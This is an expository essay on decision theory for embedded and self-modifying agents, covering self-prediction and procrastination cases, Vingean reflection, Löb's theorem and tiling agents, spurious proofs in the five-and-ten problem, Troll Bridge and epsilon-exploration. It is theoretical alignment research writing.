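Random mistakes can sometimes fix this. If the agent has a fixed chance at every step of taking any of its possible actions by mistake, it will occasionally end up in the water and see itself swim. Wyeth's agent then learns the correct values of its options, taking its mistakes into account, provided that its hypotheses include the sources of error. Such an agent could also learn that it misbehaves in the radioactive room and stay out.

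### Choosing only plans one will follow

A program can plan around its own later behaviour without an oracle if it has a copy of its own rules. *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an agent that has to cross a grid. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a common design for such programs.) The agent's developer expected open ground and told it always to step to the square nearest its destination. When the agent meets a wall, it keeps stepping right and then left, and never gets past.

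The improved agent simulates its own rule before it moves. If the simulation returns to a square it has already visited, the agent will get stuck if it follows the rule. It can then drop the goal, which saves the effort, or search for a detour, stopping as soon as it finds a square from which the old rule will succeed. Simulating the rule takes much less work than considering every possible path. With eight moves per square, there are about a billion ten-step paths, but the rule would follow only one. The early tests assumed a perfect model of the grid. Hübner and colleagues also compared leaving the usual path as early as possible with leaving it as late as possible. With a single straight wall, leaving late required the least searching and the fewest departures from the developer's rule.

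The grid agent cannot get round a wall by following its usual rule. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz considered people who can carry out a plan but will later prefer not to. Suppose someone counts anything after today at half its value. Today she plans to make an effort of 7 tomorrow for a reward of 10 the day after, because half of 10 exceeds half of 7. Tomorrow the effort will count as 7 but the reward will still count as only 5, so she will drop the plan. Strotz showed that such reversals can happen unless people discount the future at a constant rate.

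Someone who foresees the reversal can bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. If she doesn't, Strotz recommended that she choose the best plan she will actually follow. In the unwilling version of the puzzle, where the agent gives up 80% of the time, the plan to take the risky option and do the work looks worth 1 but yields 0.2 on average. The safe option yields 0.6. If a device made the agent finish the work but reduced its payoff by 0.1, the agent would get 0.9 by using it. The device wouldn't help an agent that couldn't solve the puzzle.

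### Professor Procrastinate

Strotz's advice is prudent, but philosophers disagree about whether a person ought to follow it. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the case of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. He is able to, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would let the editor ask somebody else.

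Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, argued that he ought to decline because of what would actually happen if he accepted. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists agree that he ought to accept and write the review, as a single course of action, but deny that this implies he ought to accept.

Backward induction resembles possibilism, and averaging over one's later actions resembles actualism, but the first resemblance is imperfect. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* studies cases in which the best course of action is "up to you", which requires that there be no obstacle or compulsion and that you know how to do each thing involved. Someone may be able to make every sound in a German sentence, but if he doesn't know which sounds to make, complimenting his cook in German isn't an option for him.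 Similarly, entering the right code isn't an option for an agent that can press every key but can't solve the puzzle. A possibilist could therefore tell this agent to take the safe option, but backward induction doesn't support that advice because it counts every code as available.

When the later self is merely unwilling, the actualist answer can sound like an excuse. David Enoch gives the example of someone who is told to save a drowning child and answers, "but I'm not gonna." White agrees that present unwillingness doesn't cancel a reason to act, but he doesn't think this shows that predicted unwillingness is irrelevant to what one should do now. Suppose you want to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel once she is on the phone. White thinks it is arguably right to send an email instead.

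### Deciding without predicting

Some philosophers have argued that people shouldn't predict their own choices while they are deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If you are wondering whether to get out of bed, the probability that you will stay there is no reason to stay or to get up. White accepts the argument but points out that it covers only the choice you are making now, so you can still predict your later ones. Self-AIXI likewise maximises over its present action and predicts its later ones. An agent that is certain of its present action raises a separate puzzle about how agents compare their options.

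Berislav Marušić objects more broadly that if something is up to you, you should settle whether you will do it by weighing the reasons for doing it. If you settle it by looking at evidence about yourself, he argues, you treat it as if it weren't up to you, and so evade responsibility. White replies that when you predict you will be cruel on the phone, you accept only that you can't settle the matter now. You can still regard the later choice as yours and hold yourself responsible for it. White considers your unreliability a fault that you have to deal with, but sees no fault in taking account of it.

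In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) argues that the discussion has focused too much on failures. She starts with "happy cases", in which people confidently predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Suppose a close friend is certain that you will decide to adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgement, so you are certain too, but you haven't yet worked through the decision. When you do, you don't have to forget the prediction. Confidence in your later resolve may even be one of your reasons for starting, as when someone decides to become a whistle-blower because she knows she won't back down. Similarly, the agent in the puzzle takes the risky option when it learns that its chance of success is 0.9.

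Hieronymi distinguishes predicting whether you will do something, which depends on evidence, from deciding whether to do it, which depends on reasons for acting. She also distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that your decisions can't affect. A genetic condition may have a 30% chance of causing a fatal illness whatever you do, so you can only plan around it. But even if you are certain to decide to adopt, your decision still brings the adoption about. This distinction helps to separate inability from unwillingness. An agent that can't solve the puzzle will fail whatever it decides at the box, whereas a procrastinator's failure depends on his decision even if everyone can predict it.

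Hieronymi agrees that something is wrong with Procrastinate, but she thinks the problem is his disunity, since he can't rely on his later self to act on the reasons he accepts now. She regards this as ordinary weakness of will. The best response is a strategy that gets the review written, such as a bet that makes failure expensive. If he can't find one, she thinks he should decline the review. Just resolving to try harder would be irresponsible when his failure would harm other people.

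Allowing for your own failures can still go too far. White describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has told him something embarrassing, and he reasons that since he will eventually reveal it anyway, he may as well do it now and get a laugh. An expected-value calculation might support him. White responds with a rule against opportunism, under which a benefit can't justify the second-best course if getting it conflicts with the best one. Pierre could get the laugh only by betraying his friend, so it can't justify telling the secret now. Sparing your mother's feelings can help justify a second-best course, because the best one, a kind phone call, would also spare them.

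White's rule can reverse the result of the expected-value approach. Suppose Procrastinate's review would be worth 10 and another reviewer's would be worth 1. Declining would also let him go to a dinner worth 3, which clashes with the editor's briefing for reviewers. If he has a 20% chance of writing the review, accepting is worth 2 and declining is worth 4, so he should decline on the expected-value approach. White's rule excludes the dinner, because it is a reason against the best course and the review outweighs it. That leaves 2 for accepting and 1 for declining, so he shouldn't decline. If his chance were only 5%, accepting would be worth 0.5, and he could decline.

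Hieronymi reaches a similar verdict on Pierre but explains it differently. White objects to treating a flaw in one's character as an opportunity, whereas Hieronymi objects that Pierre acts now on the kind of reason he thinks would be a bad one later. Both would accept a second Pierre, who tells the secret today because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do much more damage.

White is less sure what to think about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes so that she won't have to spend $10 on another if she relapses. Saving money is compatible with quitting, so she isn't exploiting her weakness, but keeping the packet makes quitting harder. White considers a further rule that would discount costs of this kind, but he sees that expected value may be enough to explain her mistake. If Patty has an 80% chance of relapsing, throwing the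 packet away costs her $8 on average. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw it away if that raises her chance of success by more than 0.08 percentage points.

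## Trusting a later self whose actions cannot be predicted

Professor Procrastinate has to plan around a later self that does less than he hopes, but a later self can also do better than the planner could. A chess player who thinks for another minute expects to choose a better move, but she can't say which move it will be, because if she knew, she could play it now. Backward induction can't help her, because it requires working out every later action before the first one. She needs a reason to trust her later self that doesn't depend on predicting its actions.

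### Alice, Bob and Vingean agency

In 2022 Demski described how such an agent, Alice, looks to an observer, Bob. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as well as she would by following the best plan he could think of. He can't predict her actions, so he can narrow down what will happen only by considering which outcomes serve her goals. Demski called this Vingean agency, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself.

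Bob gains little from modelling Alice's beliefs separately from his own. Suppose Alice wants some cheese, which Bob thinks is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and he is sure she knows where it is. Her probability for "left" is then either 0 or 1, but Bob's expected value for it is 0.5, the same as his own probability. When she turns left, he concludes that the cheese is on the left, and their beliefs agree again.

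One reader objected that Bob can know what Alice believes without being able to use it. If she has just invented general relativity, he may know that she thinks time and space are relative, but he has to make his own predictions with Newton's physics. Demski answered that Bob can accept her claim as true without understanding it, so he still doesn't need a second set of beliefs. He was less certain about a case in which Alice covers a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't divide into equations. To predict what she writes next, Bob would need a special model of her behaviour.

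If Bob comes to understand more than Alice, he may be able to work out each of her moves. Knowing her goals then adds nothing to his predictions, and her Vingean agency disappears. Most agents fall between these extremes. Demski put ants near the predictable end because he understood how they find the food in his house. He still usually thought of them as simply finding it, since that takes less effort than going through the details. Describing an agent by its goals can therefore remain useful after its actions become predictable, as long as predicting them takes work.

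Demski suggested that Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power is arguably one way to formalise Vingean agency. The measure is based on how improbable a good result would otherwise be, and an observer can expect that result without knowing how the agent will reach it. He put Flint's optimising systems, which reach a small target from many starting points, at the opposite extreme, because the observer knows the whole system and can follow its path. A driver taking a passenger to an airport through an unfamiliar city has Vingean agency from the passenger's point of view. Someone who could predict every turn of the wheel would instead see the car and driver as a system moving towards its target.

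Another reader didn't see why it is a problem that agency vanishes on close inspection, since every abstraction loses its use once somebody can compute the details. For example, Archimedes' principle predicts that a helium balloon will rise. Someone who could track every molecule in and around the balloon wouldn't need the principle, but that is no objection to the idea of density.

Demski replied that his concern was with expected utility theory, which he considered in many ways the best-developed account of agency. Its standard theorems assume an observer who knows every choice an agent would make, including choices it will never face, and then find probabilities and utilities that fit those choices. Vingean agency is invisible to such an observer. He compared this to trying to understand entropy without any notion of uncertainty. The balloon example shows that Vingean agency is just as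 real even though it depends on what the observer can compute. Demski's reply explains why planners in particular need the concept, since a planner can't know every choice that a better-informed later self would make.

### What a better-informed self is worth

Suppose a hidden switch points left or right with equal odds. An agent has to move left or right, and only the matching move pays 1. If the planner fixes the move now, its best plan is worth 0.5. If it leaves the move to a later self that will see the switch, it can expect a payoff of 1. The planner is comparing two quantities:

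best move for the average state = 0.5

average over states of the best move = 1

To the planner, the later self is still equally likely to go left or right. If the planner recorded only those odds, it would value that self at 0.5, the same as one that tosses a coin. It can value the later self more highly if it also records that the move will match the switch, whichever way the switch points.

The planner has to assume that its later self will share its goal. A later self that wanted the move not to match would use its knowledge to bring the payoff down to 0, which is worse than an ignorant later self would do. If the later self shares the planner's goal with probability q and otherwise opposes it, leaving the move to the later self has an expected payoff of q, so the planner should do so only if q is above one half.

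Deferring can also be a mistake if the later self will have forgotten something the planner knows. If the planner has a clue that is right 80% of the time, but its later self will have forgotten it and have only a sensor that is right 70% of the time, waiting lowers the expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.7. If the later self remembers the clue, it can still expect a payoff of at least 0.8, because it can ignore the sensor.

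Finally, the later self must use what it sees competently. If it acts on the switch with probability c and otherwise moves at random, its expected value is (1 + c)/2. Random lapses therefore reduce the advantage but never make it negative. A self that regularly read the switch backwards would do worse than a coin toss.

In this example the planner can't predict the move, but it can write down the later self's whole policy, which is to go where the switch points. Suppose instead that the correct move is left if the quadrillionth digit of pi is even and right if it is odd. The later self will have time to calculate the digit, but the planner doesn't. As with the puzzle on the locked box, there is no observation to wait for, yet the planner can't predict which way the later self will go.

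According to the Vingean Principle, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe it in *Understanding Trust*, a theory of trust must allow for a planner that can't predict what its later self will do. The planner has to rely on more abstract properties, such as what the later self aims at and how it checks its work. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess program with a model of itself. The program can't predict its future thoughts, but it wouldn't spend another minute thinking if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

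### Löb's theorem

An agent could justify trusting its later self by proving that the later self is reliable. Fallenstein and Soares pose this problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) for a self-improving agent, which has to reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had earlier studied agents that will approve building very similar agents with similar goals, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They called such agents "tiling" because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

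Proof is a demanding standard, but an agent that rewrites itself many times may need it because small risks of error add up. Suppose an agent rewrites itself a billion times, its mistakes are independent, and none can be undone. To have a 99% chance of making no mistakes, it must keep the chance of a mistake per rewrite to about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary reasoning rarely gives that much confidence. The argument is weaker if later versions can find and repair earlier mistakes.

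*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), an earlier paper by Fallenstein and Soares, describes a simple proof-based agent. The agent has a safe default, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. This component may suggest another action, but it must supply a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it follows the default.

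An outside observer can see that this agent should never do worse than its default, because it either follows the default or has a proof that its action is at least as good. The agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design, because the argument assumes that whatever the proof system proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents the agent from assuming this about its own system.

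The theorem applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the system proves "if this system proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then it also proves S. A system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement can be trusted only when it can prove the statement anyway. For example, to prove that its proofs of "0 equals 1" can be trusted, the system would have to prove that it will never reach a contradiction. Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system can prove this about itself.

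The agent doesn't know which action its successor will choose, so for every possible action, it has to vouch for any proof that the action is at least as good as the successor's default. By Löb's theorem, it could do that only if it could already prove that every possible action, after every observation, is at least as good as the default. In the example with the switch, suppose the default is standing still, which has a payoff of 0.5. The agent would have to prove that moving the wrong way, which has a payoff of 0, is at least as good. A reliable system can't prove that, so the agent can't approve the successor in this way.

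The agent could instead work out what the successor will do in each case and check each action. That avoids Löb's theorem, but it requires the agent to do the successor's thinking in advance, which is impossible in the digit-of-pi example.

*a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. A sensible sequence should continue indefinitely. All the agents search for proofs in the same formal system. The first failure of self-trust occurs when the next agent starts by considering whether to explode. The present agent can't prove that its successor won't find a false proof in favour of exploding, because that would amount to proving that their shared system is consistent.

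The problem remains for reasoners with limited memory and speed, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for them too. But the theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each program will find it, and both will cooperate. Their proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate.

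### A button that nobody presses

An agent that could trust its own proof system completely would face a different danger, because it might put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to get pressed, no matter when. If it doesn't press the button now, it will be in the same position at the next step. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so it concludes that waiting is safe. Every later self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

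Unlike Professor Procrastinate, this agent has no weakness of will. Each self would press the button as soon as it found that it had to, and it waits only because it trusts the next one. Because there is no deadline, every self has a successor to rely on, and the button is never pressed. A deadline would solve the problem by leaving the last self without a successor.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory as its proof system can't vouch for its successor's proofs, so it can't approve waiting and presses the button by default. The same restriction stops the agent from making harmless changes to itself and from procrastinating for ever, so a remedy that allows those changes could also let it procrastinate again.

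Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they consider it a natural one for reasoning about a program's source code. In any case, the procrastination paradox doesn't depend on proofs, since it also affects an earlier system that used probabilities to try to get round Löb's theorem.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker proof system than its parent's. T0 is ordinary set theory, T1 is T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6. It can't procrastinate for ever, because after seven delays a self that uses T0 will have to press the button. But it also can't rewrite itself more than seven times this way.

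Fallenstein and Soares report a better result, an infinite sequence of reliable systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable about certain claims. An agent can then approve an unlimited series of rewrites. The claims must be ones that a computer could check up to any given time, such as "the agent never destroys the world". "Somebody will eventually press the button" doesn't qualify, since no finite amount of waiting could prove it false. The method extends to comparisons of total reward, provided that the agent discounts later rewards enough for the total to be finite.

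*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares several designs. Two of them, endless chains called waterfalls, still have to change the agent's proof system at each step. A third, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact future copy of itself, but only for some of its goals.

| | Unlimited successors | Avoids the procrastination paradox | Trusts an unchanged later self |
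|---|---|---|---|
| Finite descending chain | no | yes | no |
| Marcello's waterfall | yes | no | no |
| Consistency waterfall | yes | yes | no |
| Model polymorphism | yes | yes | for some goals |

The last column matters because an agent with a strict safety rule may be unable to prove that it will still be safe tomorrow if it stays as it is, which would give it a reason to destroy itself. A waterfall agent can instead replace itself with a slightly different successor, but it will want to do so every time it examines its own code. Model polymorphism avoids this. Yudkowsky still thought that it failed the test in spirit, because it trusts a later self only because it is later.

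Agents can have the same trouble with their past selves. Suppose an agent that is short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it proved the theorem but, for the usual reason, not that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should act on "this is provable" as if it were the theorem itself, without adding the theorem to its beliefs. This makes the notebook usable, but it doesn't let the agent approve a successor whose actions it can't predict.

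None of these designs can imitate a copy, either. An agent that sees an exact copy of itself solve the problem it is facing could save effort by doing the same. A commenter doubted that an agent should ever be able to do this. If somebody told the agent that it was about to take a certain action, it could conclude that the action must be safe and take it, whatever the action was. The summary responds by requiring that the copy made the decision on its own, since, as with the button, somebody in the chain has to check the action.

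An engineer has an easier task than the agent, because the engineer can believe that a proof system is reliable without proving it inside that system. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each change. Amin thinks this would make it possible to prove properties of such programs, and that advances in verification and language models have made it more practical. Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about the reliability of proofs it hasn't yet seen, but it doesn't prevent checking the proof of a single change.

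### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that maximises expected utility might be able to trust itself more easily. Demski and colleagues sketch some results of this kind for agents that take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned their situation. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, an agent that selects its whole policy at once never gains by rewriting itself, because any policy that includes a rewrite has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without one. But this result involves hardly any trust, because a single calculation settles every later action. The chess player needs to trust her later self because she can't choose her whole policy in advance.

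An agent that chooses one action at a time is closer to a controller, and its separate choices can leave it worse off than it needed to be. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second, though it knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability r, pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so it will press red if r is above two thirds. An agent that holds this belief on both attempts will press red twice, which makes its belief correct but earns it $5 instead of $10.

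To prove that the step-by-step agent has no reason to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it faces no traps of this kind and that each rewrite changes only one later choice. They also have to assume that the agent can value a later choice before working out what it will choose. For example, if two later actions have expected values of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent must value "whichever action I find to be best" at 0.6 or more, even before it has calculated which action is which. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle.

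The anonymous document *Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to weaken this assumption by letting the agent undervalue its later choice, as long as the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. That would suit a bounded agent better. The earlier proof remains a sketch for idealised agents, and its assumption about traps excludes the cases where self-trust is most likely to fail.

### Selves that distrust one another

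A model from March 2026 covers one of those cases. It treats an agent's successive selves as separate players who all receive the same discounted reward. Each self sees the whole history, has beliefs about its successors, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward given those beliefs. An agent is locally rational in this model if every self does this. The selves agree completely about what they want, unlike the people Strotz described, who disagree with their later selves because their preferences change over time.

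Suppose each self can choose a payoff of 0, 1 or 2, and a payoff one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Always taking 2 would be worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. But suppose every self follows a different rule: take 1 as long as every earlier self has taken 1, and otherwise take 0. Conforming for ever is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

If a self takes 2, its successors take 0 forever, so its total is 2 and it would do better to conform. Every self predicts the others correctly and none can gain by deviating, yet the agent gets only half of what it could.

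Like the swimmer who never jumps in, this agent stays with a poor option because of what it expects of itself. The swimmer's forecast is mistaken, but these selves would carry out the punishment if they followed their rule. The agent also has to care enough about the future, because conforming is worth 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, which exceeds 2 only if γ is above one half.

The weak point is that the punishment is not credible. Suppose one self does take 2. Under the rule, the next self must take 0, and if its successors also obey, its total will be 0. By taking 2 instead, it would get at least 2, even if all its successors kept punishing. The punishment is therefore irrational for each self that has to carry it out. The agent still counts as locally rational because the definition covers only choices that actually come up, and since no self ever deviates, no self ever has to choose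 whether to punish.

Game theorists have a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires every player to choose well after every possible history. Here it rules out the bad pattern completely. Let W be the lowest value the agent could be left with after any history. Any self can take 2 and then be left with at least W, counted at 0.9, so

W ≥ 2 + 0.9W

which means that W is at least 20. That is also the most the agent can get, so the selves must always take 2.

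The model's proponent doesn't think subgame perfection settles the question. If agents can fix their whole policy at the start, they can also commit to threats. If they reconsider after each step, subgame perfection doesn't account for the fact that real people carry out punishments even when this harms the punisher, often from vengefulness. This seems a fair point about people who want to deter others, but it is less persuasive here, since all the selves want the same reward and would gain nothing by keeping the threat.

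Doubt about the threat could also break the bad pattern. Suppose a self thinks its successors will, with probability q, punish it for deviating, and will otherwise take 2 for ever. Deviating is then worth 2 + 18(1 − q), which is more than 10 if q is below about 56%.

The proposed remedy is a shared identity, a simple picture of oneself that every self respects and expects the others to respect. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who she is, without calculating how one drink would affect her later choices. Such an identity gives all the selves a clear rule to follow, so they do not need to reason about one another's beliefs. George Ainslie's account of willpower is similar but relies more on prediction. In his view, each temptation a person resists gives her more reason to expect to resist the next, and each lapse gives her less.

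The idea is still a conjecture, and the model has no formal definition of identity yet. It also doesn't determine which identity an agent will adopt. "I always take 2" would give the selves in the example 20, but "I never take more than 1" is just as clear a rule and would keep them at 10. In an example that accompanies the model, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working but stays up late, because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early. His identity keeps his days consistent with one another, but it doesn't give him the reason he needs to trust tomorrow's self.

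## How an agent inside the world can compare its actions

The planners who worried about their later selves knew how good the outcome of each option would be. An embedded agent has to work that out from inside the world, and Demski's 2019 post *Selection vs Control* ends on this puzzle. He observed that decision theory looks at a controller from the inside and turns its problem into one of selection, in which the controller lists the possible actions, scores each one and takes the best. He was unsure how this could apply to a thing in the world, which only ever takes one action.

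Simulated annealing can score any set of weights by passing it to a function, and Alexei, the video-game player, can score his button presses in much the same way. Emmy, who lives inside her world, has no such function, so she needs another way to score the actions she doesn't take.

### The missing function

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will output exactly one action, so anyone comparing that action with the alternatives has to describe a world in which the same program takes a different action.

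Philosophers face the same difficulty with people. If the laws of nature are deterministic, it seems that had you chosen differently, either a law would have failed or the universe would have started differently. Gallow recently proposed a theory meant to avoid both conclusions, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is not convinced by it.

An obvious approach is to use conditional probability, which treats the action as a piece of news and asks what else is likely given that news. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take a $5 bill and leave a $10 bill. Its probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10 bill is then

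P(takes the ten and gets $10) / P(takes the ten) = 0/0

which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the fraction meaningful but doesn't make the answer sensible. Suppose the left road is worth 5 and the right road 10, and an agent always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which costs it 100. Given that it goes right, it must be damaged, so it values the right road at 10 − 100 = −90. It therefore goes left, and its low opinion of the right road remains correct as a conditional expectation. What the agent wanted to know was how good the right road would be for an undamaged agent.

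### Five dollars or ten

An agent that reasons by proof can make the same kind of mistake without any cosmic rays. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The world is a short program that pays the agent whatever it takes. The agent knows the code of this program and its own code, which works as follows:

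1. Search for a long time for a proof of any statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes 5. This is surprising because the bills really pay 5 and 10, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take 10. It happens because of how logic treats "if". A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so whenever A is false, the statement is true, whatever B is.

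Let S be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". Suppose S has a proof short enough for the search to find. Then the agent takes 5, either because of this proof or because it found another one in favour of 5 first. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. The search finds that proof, and the agent takes 5.

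The proof is valid. "If I take 10, I get 0" is true, but only because the agent never takes 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching for longer makes the agent more likely to find the proof, and the agent can't learn from experience that taking the $10 is better because it never does so.

This program doesn't treat the two bills equally, because it takes 10 only by default. An agent that did would look for proofs about both, starting with the shortest, and take whichever bill came out better. In this simple world, this agent takes 10, since the genuine proof is short. But if somebody rewrites the world program so that it behaves identically yet is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one stays about the same length. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

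In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and acts on it only after checking that it is valid. A malicious supplier can still mislead the agent with a proof that is valid but spurious.

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein traced the problem to comparing actions. An agent that only wants at least $7 needs a single proof, that the action it takes will pay that much. Such a proof can't lead it to take the $5 bill, because it would then get less than $7, and a reliable proof system doesn't prove falsehoods. This agent never has to consider an action it doesn't take. However, if it only wants at least $4, it may settle for the $5 bill.

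Even limited comparison can lead an agent to choose badly. Fallenstein considered an agent that abandons a fallback option only for an action it can prove is better. If the fallback is the $10 bill, the agent can prove that if it takes the fallback, it gets $1, and so take the $5 bill instead. The proven statement is then true simply because the agent doesn't take the fallback.

### Playing chicken with a troll

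Spurious proofs work because the agent can prove what it won't do. The chicken rule prevents this by making the agent take any action it has proved it won't take. If its proof system is consistent, no such proof can exist, since the agent would make the proof's conclusion false.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm whose search order gives the same protection. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. Suppose it could prove that it wouldn't take some action. Anything follows from a false assumption, so it could also prove that this action led to the best outcome. It would then take the action, contradicting the first proof.

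This works only when the algorithm is choosing its own action. Suppose a program can output High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code always outputs Low. If the algorithm is used to find the best output for this program, it may select Med, because "it outputs Med" is provably false and so implies anything, including a payoff of 3. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. The algorithm also needs an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists, though they accept this in a definition of good choice.

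The chicken rule has a more serious problem, which Demski explains in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The agent maximises expected utility, except that it takes any action it assigns probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and crossing because of that exception counts as one.

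Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, but crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because crossing looked best, so it must have crossed because of the exception, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing is bad, crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing is bad, so it doesn't cross.

An agent that demands proof of safety has a reason to stay, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that weighs risks. If it thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it would cross for a bad reason, crossing should be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. Instead, the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and it would stay even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

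A commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English: if I crossed, I must have proved my own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so I had better not cross. Demski partly agreed but objected with an analogy to chess. A player working out where a move would lead shouldn't start by assuming that only a lunatic would make it. Otherwise, she might avoid a good move merely because she always avoids it. I find this persuasive as an account of why an agent compares actions, but it doesn't provide another way to compare them.

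### Learning by taking the wrong bill

Another remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each available action at random with some small probability ε, so it eventually sees what each one does.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows why an agent that learns without formal proofs needs something like this. A logical inductor assigns probabilities that behave like prices in a betting market, even to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Suppose a rich trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10 bill, and the bet is void if the agent takes the $5 bill. As long as the trader's money holds the price in place, the agent takes the $5 bill and the trader loses nothing. The false belief can survive for ever because nobody observes the results of untaken actions. With exploration, the agent sometimes takes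 the $10 bill, so the trader loses its money and the agent learns to take the $10 bill nearly all the time.

In this respect, exploration makes a controller more like a selection process, which can test its options. But a controller tests an action by taking it, so the consequences are real. If one available action is to press a button that destroys the world, and the agent takes it with a probability of 0.001 at each decision, the chance that it presses the button within 1,000 decisions is about 63%.

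Lowering the exploration rate makes disasters less frequent but also makes the agent's knowledge worse. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that a conditional estimate magnifies errors when the condition is unlikely, because it divides by the probability of the condition. If an agent crosses a bridge half the time, an error of 0.0005 in the joint probability of crossing and arriving safely becomes an error of 0.001 in the probability of arriving safely given that it crosses. If it crosses one time in 1,000, the error becomes 0.5.

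An agent also learns the wrong lesson from exploration when the result of an action depends on whether somebody expected it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. Stealing once at random may benefit the agent, since the interviewer can't foresee the theft and may not think a single lapse worth punishing. But if the agent stole habitually, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

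Garrabrant adds a predictor to the five-and-ten problem to make this precise. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes, and also gets $100 times the probability the predictor gave to its taking the $5 bill. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent is about to explore. If the agent takes the $5 bill 99% of the time, it normally gets 5 + 99 = $104. When it explores by taking the $10 bill, it gets 10 + 99 = $109, and concludes that the $10 bill is better. Each such comparison is accurate for its own round, but as the agent gradually switches, the predictor adjusts, and the agent ends up with 10 + 1 = $11 per round.

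The troll can also exploit exploration, by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. A simple reinforcement learner that starts out confident will keep crossing, while one that starts out doubtful will cross only when it explores, and will learn that crossing is bad. An exploring logical inductor may cross safely many times, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops.

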